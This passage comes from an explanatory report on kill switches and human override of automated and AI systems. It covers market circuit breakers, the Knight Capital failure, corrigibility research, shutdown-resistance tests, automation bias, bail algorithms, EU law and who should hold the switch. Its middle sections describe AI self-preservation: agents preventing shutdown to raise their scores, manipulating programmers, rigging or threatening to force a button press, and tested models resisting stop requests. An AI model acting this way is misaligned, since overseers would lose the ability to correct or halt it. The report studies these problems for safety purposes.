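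Investigators will need the logs, the alerts and the exact version of the software that was running. The system should store copies where neither a fault nor the stop can erase them. Cutting the power wipes a computer's working memory, so staff should save its contents first if there is time. The records should show which part of the system took each action. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources.

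Users need to know what has stopped, what will happen to their unfinished business and when to expect service again. When trading halted on 18 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange sent a notice giving the reason and the exact reopening time, 13:11:17. The exchange had opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the limit that triggered the halt.

Trading can resume after a fixed time because the halt exists to give people time to think. Even then, each share reopens through an auction that collects orders and sets a price. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed five minutes before shares, so that traders have a price to go by. A 15-minute wait does not repair faulty software, so before restarting it, engineers should be able to explain the fault and show that the repaired version handles the recorded failures correctly. They can then try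 it on a small share of live cases. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July before the leaders of its response understood the problem, and the escapes soon resumed. The section "Dividing the switch among several holders" covers who should authorise a restart.

### Drills and the signs of an untested switch

The organisations that distribute American share prices test the market-wide breaker four times a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two tests. In 2019, they prepared to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall. A fall that large had last happened in October 1987, before the breaker existed. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports that the preparations revealed two problems. The main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways, and one of the data systems would have rejected closing prices on the day of the fall because it treated them as trades made during a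 halt. The exchanges then fixed both problems.

Drills also carry risks. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill therefore needs a checklist for returning to normal, and someone to confirm that every system is using live data again.

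An untested switch may look complete in a firm's documents. Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they functioned and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the firm's written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only identify them. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC pointed out that this is different from certifying that the controls do comply.

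Other practical signs are that nobody can say from experience how many minutes a full stop takes, the contact list includes people who have left, or alarms go to an inbox nobody reads. Staff may also discover that parts of a system they thought they had stopped are still running, as OpenAI did four days after halting its main model. A city council that wants to know whether the mayor's switch works should ask when she last tested it, how long the stop took and what went wrong.

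## Making the system accept being stopped

A drill tests the switch and the people who use it. An AI agent's own behaviour also matters, because an agent that can plan may find ways to keep running.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop

Suppose the city gives an agent a backlog of 1,000 permit applications and scores it by the number it decides. After it has decided 300, an engineer prepares to switch it off. The score will stay at 300 if the stop goes ahead, but may reach 1,000 if the agent prevents it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the problem: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore prevent the stop if it can, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

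Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that getting a system to accept being stopped becomes a problem only once it is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the shutdown button, manipulating the programmers or building other agents that have no button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps everything it builds correctable too.

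Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no reason to search for ways to interfere with the switch. They reject deducting points for interference because the agent would still gain from staying on, and would have reason to search for methods that the programmers' definition of interference did not cover.

Researchers disagree about how often real systems would resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most of the goals they might have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. In tests in 2025 and 2026, most models usually stopped when told to, but some resisted in some situations. None of the seven models that Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested in *ShutdownMod* (2026) complied with every request.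 In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad considers the evidence too weak to show that models would resist when continuing would be catastrophic.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions that would give a machine a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a machine has a plan whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only an estimate. The machine can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the person allow it or press the switch. The machine aims only to maximise value for the person.

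Suppose the machine thinks that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −12*e* | 6 − 10.8*e* |

A person who never errs allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of the larger of *U* and 0 in each case. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, because the larger of *U* and 0 is always at least as great as either. Here deferring is worth 4.8 more than acting, because it avoids a 0.4 probability of a harm of 12. The machine benefits from a working switch because the person's decision gives it information it lacked.

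Deferring is worth less if the person makes mistakes. With these numbers, acting is worth 1.2 and deferring is worth 6 − 10.8*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate, so deferring is better as long as the error rate is below about 44%. A person only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore good enough. But if the machine assigns a 99% probability to its plan being good, acting is worth 9.78 and deferring 9.9 − 10.02*e*, so deferring is better only if the error rate is below about 1.2%. The machine's confidence may also be part of the fault, as when a permit program misreads the flood map and therefore rates bad permits as almost certainly good.

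Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, but one that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does its job badly, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything. The researchers also caution that their model treats the person's decision as the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn about *U* in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information it needs and then decide for itself.

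The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Suppose a permit agent has read a soil report that the clerk can't see, while the clerk has visited the site, which the agent can't. The report may be good or poor and the site dry or wet, and all four combinations are equally likely. A permit is worth 10 if the report is good and the site is dry, 2 if only one of these is true, and −12 if neither is. If the agent always defers, the clerk will refuse every wet site, because a permit there is worth −5 on average, and the average value per application will be 3. The agent serves the clerk better if it issues the permit itself whenever the report is good and defers only when it is poor, which raises the average to 3.5.

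Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this can happen even when the person is perfectly rational. More communication between the person and the agent never makes the best achievable result worse, but a limited channel can make the agent defer less often. In the permit example, the agent could show the clerk the report. Sharing an agent's reasons is harder when they run to millions of records and the person has a few minutes to decide.

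### Safe interruptibility

An agent may also learn from experience to avoid being stopped. In Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

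Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns about its task. During an interruption, the operator temporarily imposes a different behaviour on the agent. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The proof requires some early interruptions to fail at random so that the agent can explore, but the chance that an interruption takes effect must approach certainty over time.

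Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning rates an action by the best step that could follow it, so a step the operator forces on the agent does not distort the rating. Sarsa uses the step that actually followed, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by making Sarsa use the step the agent would have chosen itself.

The method assumes that the programmers have scored the task correctly. If they have not, a safely interruptible robot will go back to the wrong behaviour after every stop. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all learning methods could be made safely interruptible, and they left scheduled stops unsolved. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to finish or secure its work before a scheduled 2 a.m. shutdown, so it may leave things in a poor state. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*,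 treats the method as one part of corrigibility, because it concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions. An agent could still work out from general knowledge that a shutdown would lower its score.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues examined a way to remove that motive as well. They gave an imaginary agent one score for normal work, *U*<sub>N</sub>, and another for shutting down properly, *U*<sub>S</sub>, which applies once somebody presses the button. The agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button if shutting down scores too little, and by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if shutting down scores too much.

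Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, adds a correction to the shutdown score so that the two cases are always worth the same. For each action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*].

If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the correction adds 8 points to the shutdown score. The agent then has no incentive to make a button press more or less likely, and it does shut down when the button is pressed.

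But the agent also has no incentive to keep its switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button would improve the shutdown score, but the correction would shrink by the same amount, so the agent won't spend even a minute on it. After a stop, the machines may keep running. A designer would need to solve this before relying on the method against large groups of agents, such as those in the Hugging Face incident.

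The second failure is that the agent may arrange for its own button to be pressed. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would make a press worth 10 too. The agent builds the arm because it then scores 10 either way. An agent that cannot reach its own button might threaten to do damage if the coin lands tails, so that people would press it.

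Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating expectations might fix the second failure. They considered the first harder to fix because it comes from the balancing itself. They also pointed out that programmers would have to define "shut down", which means choosing a safe state.

### Agents that do not mind how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a theorem that shows how hard it is to avoid both of the two bad motives. As Thorstad describes it, an agent can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it. Thornley makes six assumptions, mostly about consistent choice. One is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the results it expects from staying on, and will reliably cause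 the press if it prefers the results it expects from shutting down.

Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It tries to do well in whatever time it has, but does not prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents came close to the best possible results for each length of game, and chose between lengths almost at random.

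Thorstad objects that designing agents to accept being stopped makes them less effective. In one example, an agent has two moves, or five if it first steps on a button that delays the shutdown. An ordinary agent steps on the button and collects more coins. An agent designed to accept being stopped does this only half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. A city might accept this limitation in an agent with access to its payment systems, but would have less reason to accept it in one that sorts building plans.

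Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes what happens when people ask an agent to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds in the street but still drop it when its owner tells it to. As in the off-switch game, a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may no longer prefer to continue. This is a fair reply for agents that care, but a kill switch also has to work on agents whose training failed to make them care.

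### Obedience passes power to the holder

A system that obeys every stop command gives all its power to whoever holds the switch, such as the mayor who suspends the permit program to escape its rules. A machine built on the off-switch game would treat her corrupt commands as errors and stop deferring to her once they became frequent. Safe interruptibility and utility indifference do not depend on who presses the button or why.

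Current models' obedience can also benefit outsiders. When Biyani and colleagues gave models no way to check where a request came from, the models that best obeyed genuine requests to stop also tended to be the easiest to stop with unauthorised ones. A digital signature would let an agent check who sent an order, but not whether the sender had a good reason.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, above all those that exercise government power, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal instructions. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves the people it works for and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

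Their political argument is that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to take part, partly because they may face prosecution themselves. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle (the section "How a switch gives its holder power" covers AI-assisted seizures of power). Lawsuits may not provide a substitute check. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine, permanently damaging a prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, but an AI warden is not a "person" under that law, and if the state is immune too, nobody pays damages. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI agents in sensitive government roles to prove that they follow the law before they start work. They also suggest chips that would run only certified agents.

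The proposal concerns illegal actions in general, and applying it to stop orders creates a difficulty, because a system that judges its orders may refuse a rightful one. Suppose a city's officials issue 200 stop orders, 180 rightful and 20 corrupt, and the system judges 90% of each kind correctly. It blocks 18 corrupt orders but also 18 rightful ones, or one rightful stop for every corrupt one. The real ratio would probably be worse, because officials have most reason to stop a system when it is malfunctioning, and the same fault may distort its judgement of the order. A corrupt order may also look legal, because the system can't see the official's motive.

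O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open who would decide what the law means. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and a law-following agent might have to refuse to follow one. A single judge who could change how every agent reads the law would hold great power over all of them, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant to present a consensus.

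A designer can avoid part of the difficulty by making the system refuse illegal orders to act but accept every order to stop that has a valid signature. If the system misjudged an order to act, people could still switch it off. The mayor could not make it approve an illegal basement, but she could suspend it, and only rules that bind her can prevent that.

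## Letting people override individual decisions

Unlike a stop, which halts good decisions along with bad ones, an override can correct a single case. Whether it does depends largely on when the person intervenes and what resources they have.

People can override individual decisions under three common arrangements. Under prior approval, no decision takes effect until somebody agrees to it. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while somebody watches and can step in. Under appeal, somebody reviews a decision afterwards, usually because the person affected has complained.

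| Arrangement | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Enough to examine every case before it takes effect | The whole file, including facts the system did not use | To refuse, even if this slows the work down |
| Supervision | Constant attention, and a chance to act before the harm is permanent | A live view of what the system is doing, and a clear idea of what is normal | To interrupt at once without asking a superior |
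| Appeal | Days or weeks, if the claimant can wait | The system's reasons and the claimant's own evidence | To reverse the decision and make good the loss |

Prior approval needs the most staff. In the city whose program decides 300 permit applications a day, clerks could decide 50 by hand. If they must approve all 300, they can spend only a sixth as long on each application as they would deciding it by hand. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, so the review may be even weaker than that fraction suggests.

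Supervision failed at Knight Capital, where staff saw the positions growing but had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system. Appeals require people already harmed by a decision to ask for a review, and Green points out that many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so. Appeals also miss mistakes that give applicants what they asked for, such as a permit for a basement that will flood.

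### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It can make people follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

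Other medical studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure made the errors caused by automation bias larger, but did not make the bias more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 observations. However, the model displayed a wrong answer only 120 times, so the low figure is largely due to its accuracy.

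Showing the evidence behind an AI's answer can make people less likely to override it when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The difference is large, though it is based on only 48 cases.

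People with AI often outperform people without it, but that doesn't necessarily mean they improve on the AI's own performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians working with AI outperformed physicians with conventional resources, but did not demonstrably outperform the AI alone.

### Supervising AI agents

An agent's work is harder to check than a single diagnosis because the agent takes many steps and hands over something that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

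Reviewers fixed 10 of 36 such defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure usually would not have revealed the problem. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

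A visible failure made people more careful, though apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The largest experiment tested prior approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running many commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

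Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about. Real users may be more careful, but they still approve 97% of permission requests.

A second check may also add little. Testers refused just 6 commands that the classifier had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A person who saw only the doubtful cases might do better, because routine requests would not wear down their attention.

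Poor information adds to the fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that the user's review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains.

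People push back more when they are asked about something that matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Experienced users also tend to supervise the agent rather than approve each step. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. A designer could follow this pattern by asking users to approve the plan and the few irreversible steps.

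### Judges who override risk scores

Bail hearings provide evidence from decisions with real consequences. In many American courts, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override the recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, because a strict judge sees less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so they could base this estimate on similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

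Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance. The two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they used information outside the file differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

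*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that appears to contradict this. The judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm from about 70% to 75.5% but did not reduce errors. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. Based on the trial's counts, the judge overrode 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail (48%) but only 70 of 613 for release without it (11%).

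The first study held the release rate fixed, so it tested how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. The second tested the recommendations as the court received them, including how strict they were. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often, in which case a lenient judge improves the result. The court could also fix this problem by changing the cut-off, which would not depend on which judge hears the case.

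### Override as a way to favour or punish

An official who can override a system can treat two people with the same score differently. In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions for these defendants before and after the change with decisions for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. The new policy raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

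Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges who heard more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation. When Albright accounted for how individual judges responded, the gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

Politics can also change how officials use their discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their old habits, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A defendant's liberty therefore depended partly on the date of the hearing. (The section "Deciding who has the right to hold the switch" covers political override of an independent institution.)

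Such patterns can show up in a log of overrides. Suppose the permit program recommends approving 2,000 applications, half from the north of the city and half from the south, and two clerks can still refuse any of them.

| Clerk | District | Recommended for approval | Refused anyway | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| A | South | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| B | North | 200 | 50 | 25% |
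| B | South | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Both | North | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Both | South | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

Clerks override approvals for southern applicants more than twice as often as for applicants from the other district, even though each clerk treats the two districts alike. The gap arises because Clerk B overrides more approvals than the other clerk and handles most of the southern files. Retraining both clerks on bias would not address that. The city should find out why Clerk B overrides so many approvals and, in the meantime, assign files at random.

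The log should also cover overrides in the applicant's favour. Suppose the program recommends refusing 500 applications, 25 of them from donors to the mayor's campaign. Clerks approve 19 of the other 475, or 4%. At that rate, they would approve about one donor, so if they approve ten, somebody has to explain those ten decisions.

For this kind of check, the log should record the program's recommendation, the final decision, who changed it, the reason and the time spent. A high override rate does not prove that the overrides were wrong, because the program may misjudge one district. The city can test this by giving a random sample of overridden cases to a second reviewer who does not know what the first one decided. It should do the same for cases that nobody overrode, since a clerk can also harm an enemy by leaving a wrong refusal in place.

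### What European law requires

Twenty of the 41 human oversight policies that Green reviewed restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

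An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by paying somebody to click "accept". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it would not know how the score was produced.

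The test in the ruling is how much the score influences the outcome, so an organisation cannot escape Article 22 merely by adding a human reviewer after the score. The judgment does not specify how often a reviewer must disagree with the score before reliance on it stops being strong. A quota of disagreements would not help if most of them turned out like the overrides in the bail study.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets more detailed design requirements for high-risk systems, including many that decide who receives public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it,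 although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 requires systems to let their overseers remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak remedy, since in research Green cites, the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to stop using the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

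These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. (The section "Writing a legal power to stop AI systems" covers the EU's power to withdraw a model.)

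### When an override reduces error and when it moves the blame

Suppose the permit program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Clerks check all 1,000, catch half of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones. They fix 10 errors and add about 20, so the city ends up with about 30.

In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of wrong decisions that people correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they spoil. If all errors cost the same, an override reduces error when

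*de* > *f*(1 − *e*).

These clerks correct more errors than they introduce only where the program is wrong more than about 4% of the time. They would do better reviewing only the cases the program is least sure of. If it can mark 100 such cases, and 12 of them are wrong, the clerks will correct 6 errors and introduce about 2. Appeals can select cases even better, because the claimant often has information that the program lacks, such as why her employer paid her twice in one month.

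As the program improves, *e* falls and the same clerks become more likely to do harm. The city should therefore measure *d* and *f* regularly. It can slip known errors into the clerks' work and count how many they find, as long as no real permit depends on the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and says that overriding the system must not count against staff whose managers count the cases they finish.

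If clerks lack the time, information or authority to find errors, their approval mainly determines who gets blamed. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not made the decision to use it.

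Blame can also move away from the person who makes the decision. Albright (2025), in a later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that Kentucky's judges became more lenient partly because a recommendation meant that some of the blame for a released defendant's crime would go to whoever had designed the policy. Both effects can occur at once, with a clerk following the program for protection while the director blames the clerk for signing the decision.

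In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that distinguish real control from this kind of arrangement. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. A benefits program that cuts off a claimant because two months' wages arrived together fails this condition, since the rule is meant to stop payments to people who no longer need help. The second, tracing, requires the system's behaviour to lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

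A person at the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. The program could satisfy the tracking condition without a clerk if its designers built it to recognise a double payment. A clerk who approves 300 files a day without understanding the program satisfies neither tracking nor tracing. Tracing can lead instead to a designer or a director, who often has the power to prevent the error.

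Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Critics could fairly object that this rule compares the algorithm with an ideal, when the clerks it replaces may do worse than it does. The same test can settle this if the city also gives the planted errors to clerks working without the program. If the clerks who check the program's decisions miss most of the errors, the city should narrow what they check and put the name of the official who chose the program on the permits.

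## Deciding who has the right to hold the switch

Stopping the permit program affects everyone who depends on it, including people who think the stop is a mistake. Whoever holds the switch therefore needs legitimacy as well as the technical means to use it. Legitimacy here means that people have reason to respect the holder's right to give the order, even when they disagree with the order.

Political scientists distinguish three tests of legitimacy: how the holder got the power (input), how the holder uses it (throughput), and whether the results justify the arrangement (output). The same stop can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a former employee of the city's software supplier still has a password and switches off the program on the day it misreads the flood map. The result is good, but nobody gave him the power. The city charter does give the mayor the power, but she misuses it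 if she suspends the program, without giving reasons, so that her staff can favour her friends. If she publishes her evidence, hears objections and turns out to be wrong about the surge in permits, the stop was a mistake, but she had the right to order it. She keeps that right after one such mistake, though a long run of them would give the council reason to hand the switch to somebody else.

### Comparing the candidates

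The table applies the tests to eight possible holders. Its last two columns deal mainly with results.

| Candidate | How it gets the power | How it would use it | Strongest case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ownership of the model and contracts with users | In private, with whatever reasons it chooses to give | Knows the model best and can act in minutes | Loses revenue from every stop |
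| Operator | Responsibility for the work it gave the system | Under its own rules; a public body also under administrative law | Sees the effects first | May depend on the system, or want to escape its rules |
| Regulator | A statute | By published standards, usually with an appeal | Has expertise and no stake in sales | Gets most of its facts from the company |
| Minister | An elected government and a statute | Quickly, often on confidential advice | Parliament or voters can remove the minister | Can use the switch against opponents |
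| Court | The constitution and statutes | After hearing both sides, with written reasons | Independent of company and minister | Waits until somebody brings a case |
| Legislature | Election | By open debate and vote | Gives the losing side a voice | Slow, and may not be sitting |
| Citizens' panel | Selection by lot under a statute | By discussion after hearing experts | No member's income or career depends on the answer | Cannot assemble in an hour, and nobody can vote it out |
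| International body | A treaty | By rules that member states agree | Can respond to harm that crosses borders | Needs states to carry out its orders |

Commentators disagree about whether the developer should hold the switch. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs argues that AI companies are best placed to hold control, because policing criminal uses from outside would mean monitoring everyone's use of AI. Mike Litvinenko, who runs Eximion, would let developers keep their own emergency stops but give the formal authority to a public body with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight.

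A developer's switch also covers only its own models. The campaign group ControlAI, arguing for government switches in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, points out that a developer who notices a serious fault in another company's system might need hours or days to persuade the right people to stop it.

A minister could order several companies to stop at once, but a statute can supply that power without saying when to use it. The US Commerce Department used export control law to cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whose argument Small Wars Journal summarises, objects that no coherent legal framework governs when or by what standard the government should do this. (The section "Judging a stop order: the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026" examines the order.)

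An international body, by contrast, may lack authority over the leading developers. Demetrius Floudas, an AI lawyer quoted by TechRound, reports that in February 2026 the ministers of the Digital Cooperation Organisation gave a mandate to start work on a binding treaty on AI risk. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the organisation, so the treaty would not cover most of the leading developers unless those countries also signed.

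No candidate passes all three tests for every kind of stop, and the holder needs more authority for longer and broader stops. An operator that halts its own system for an hour needs little authority beyond its responsibility for that system. A shutdown that closes other people's businesses for weeks needs a holder who is accountable to those people, and a developer acting alone is not. Ryoji Morii, another of TechRound's commentators, warns that concentrated power invites abuse and diffuse power is useless in an emergency (the section "Dividing the switch among several holders" covers combinations).

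### The argument for human override

In the democratic argument, an independent agency or a public computer program has authority over citizens only because an elected body delegated it. That body still answers for the results, so it should be able to take the authority back. Ian Macfarlane, who ran Australia's central bank from 1996 to 2006, used this argument to defend the government's power to override the bank. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, he told a Senate inquiry that central bank independence "is not God given". Elected governments delegated it because they thought it would lead to better decisions.

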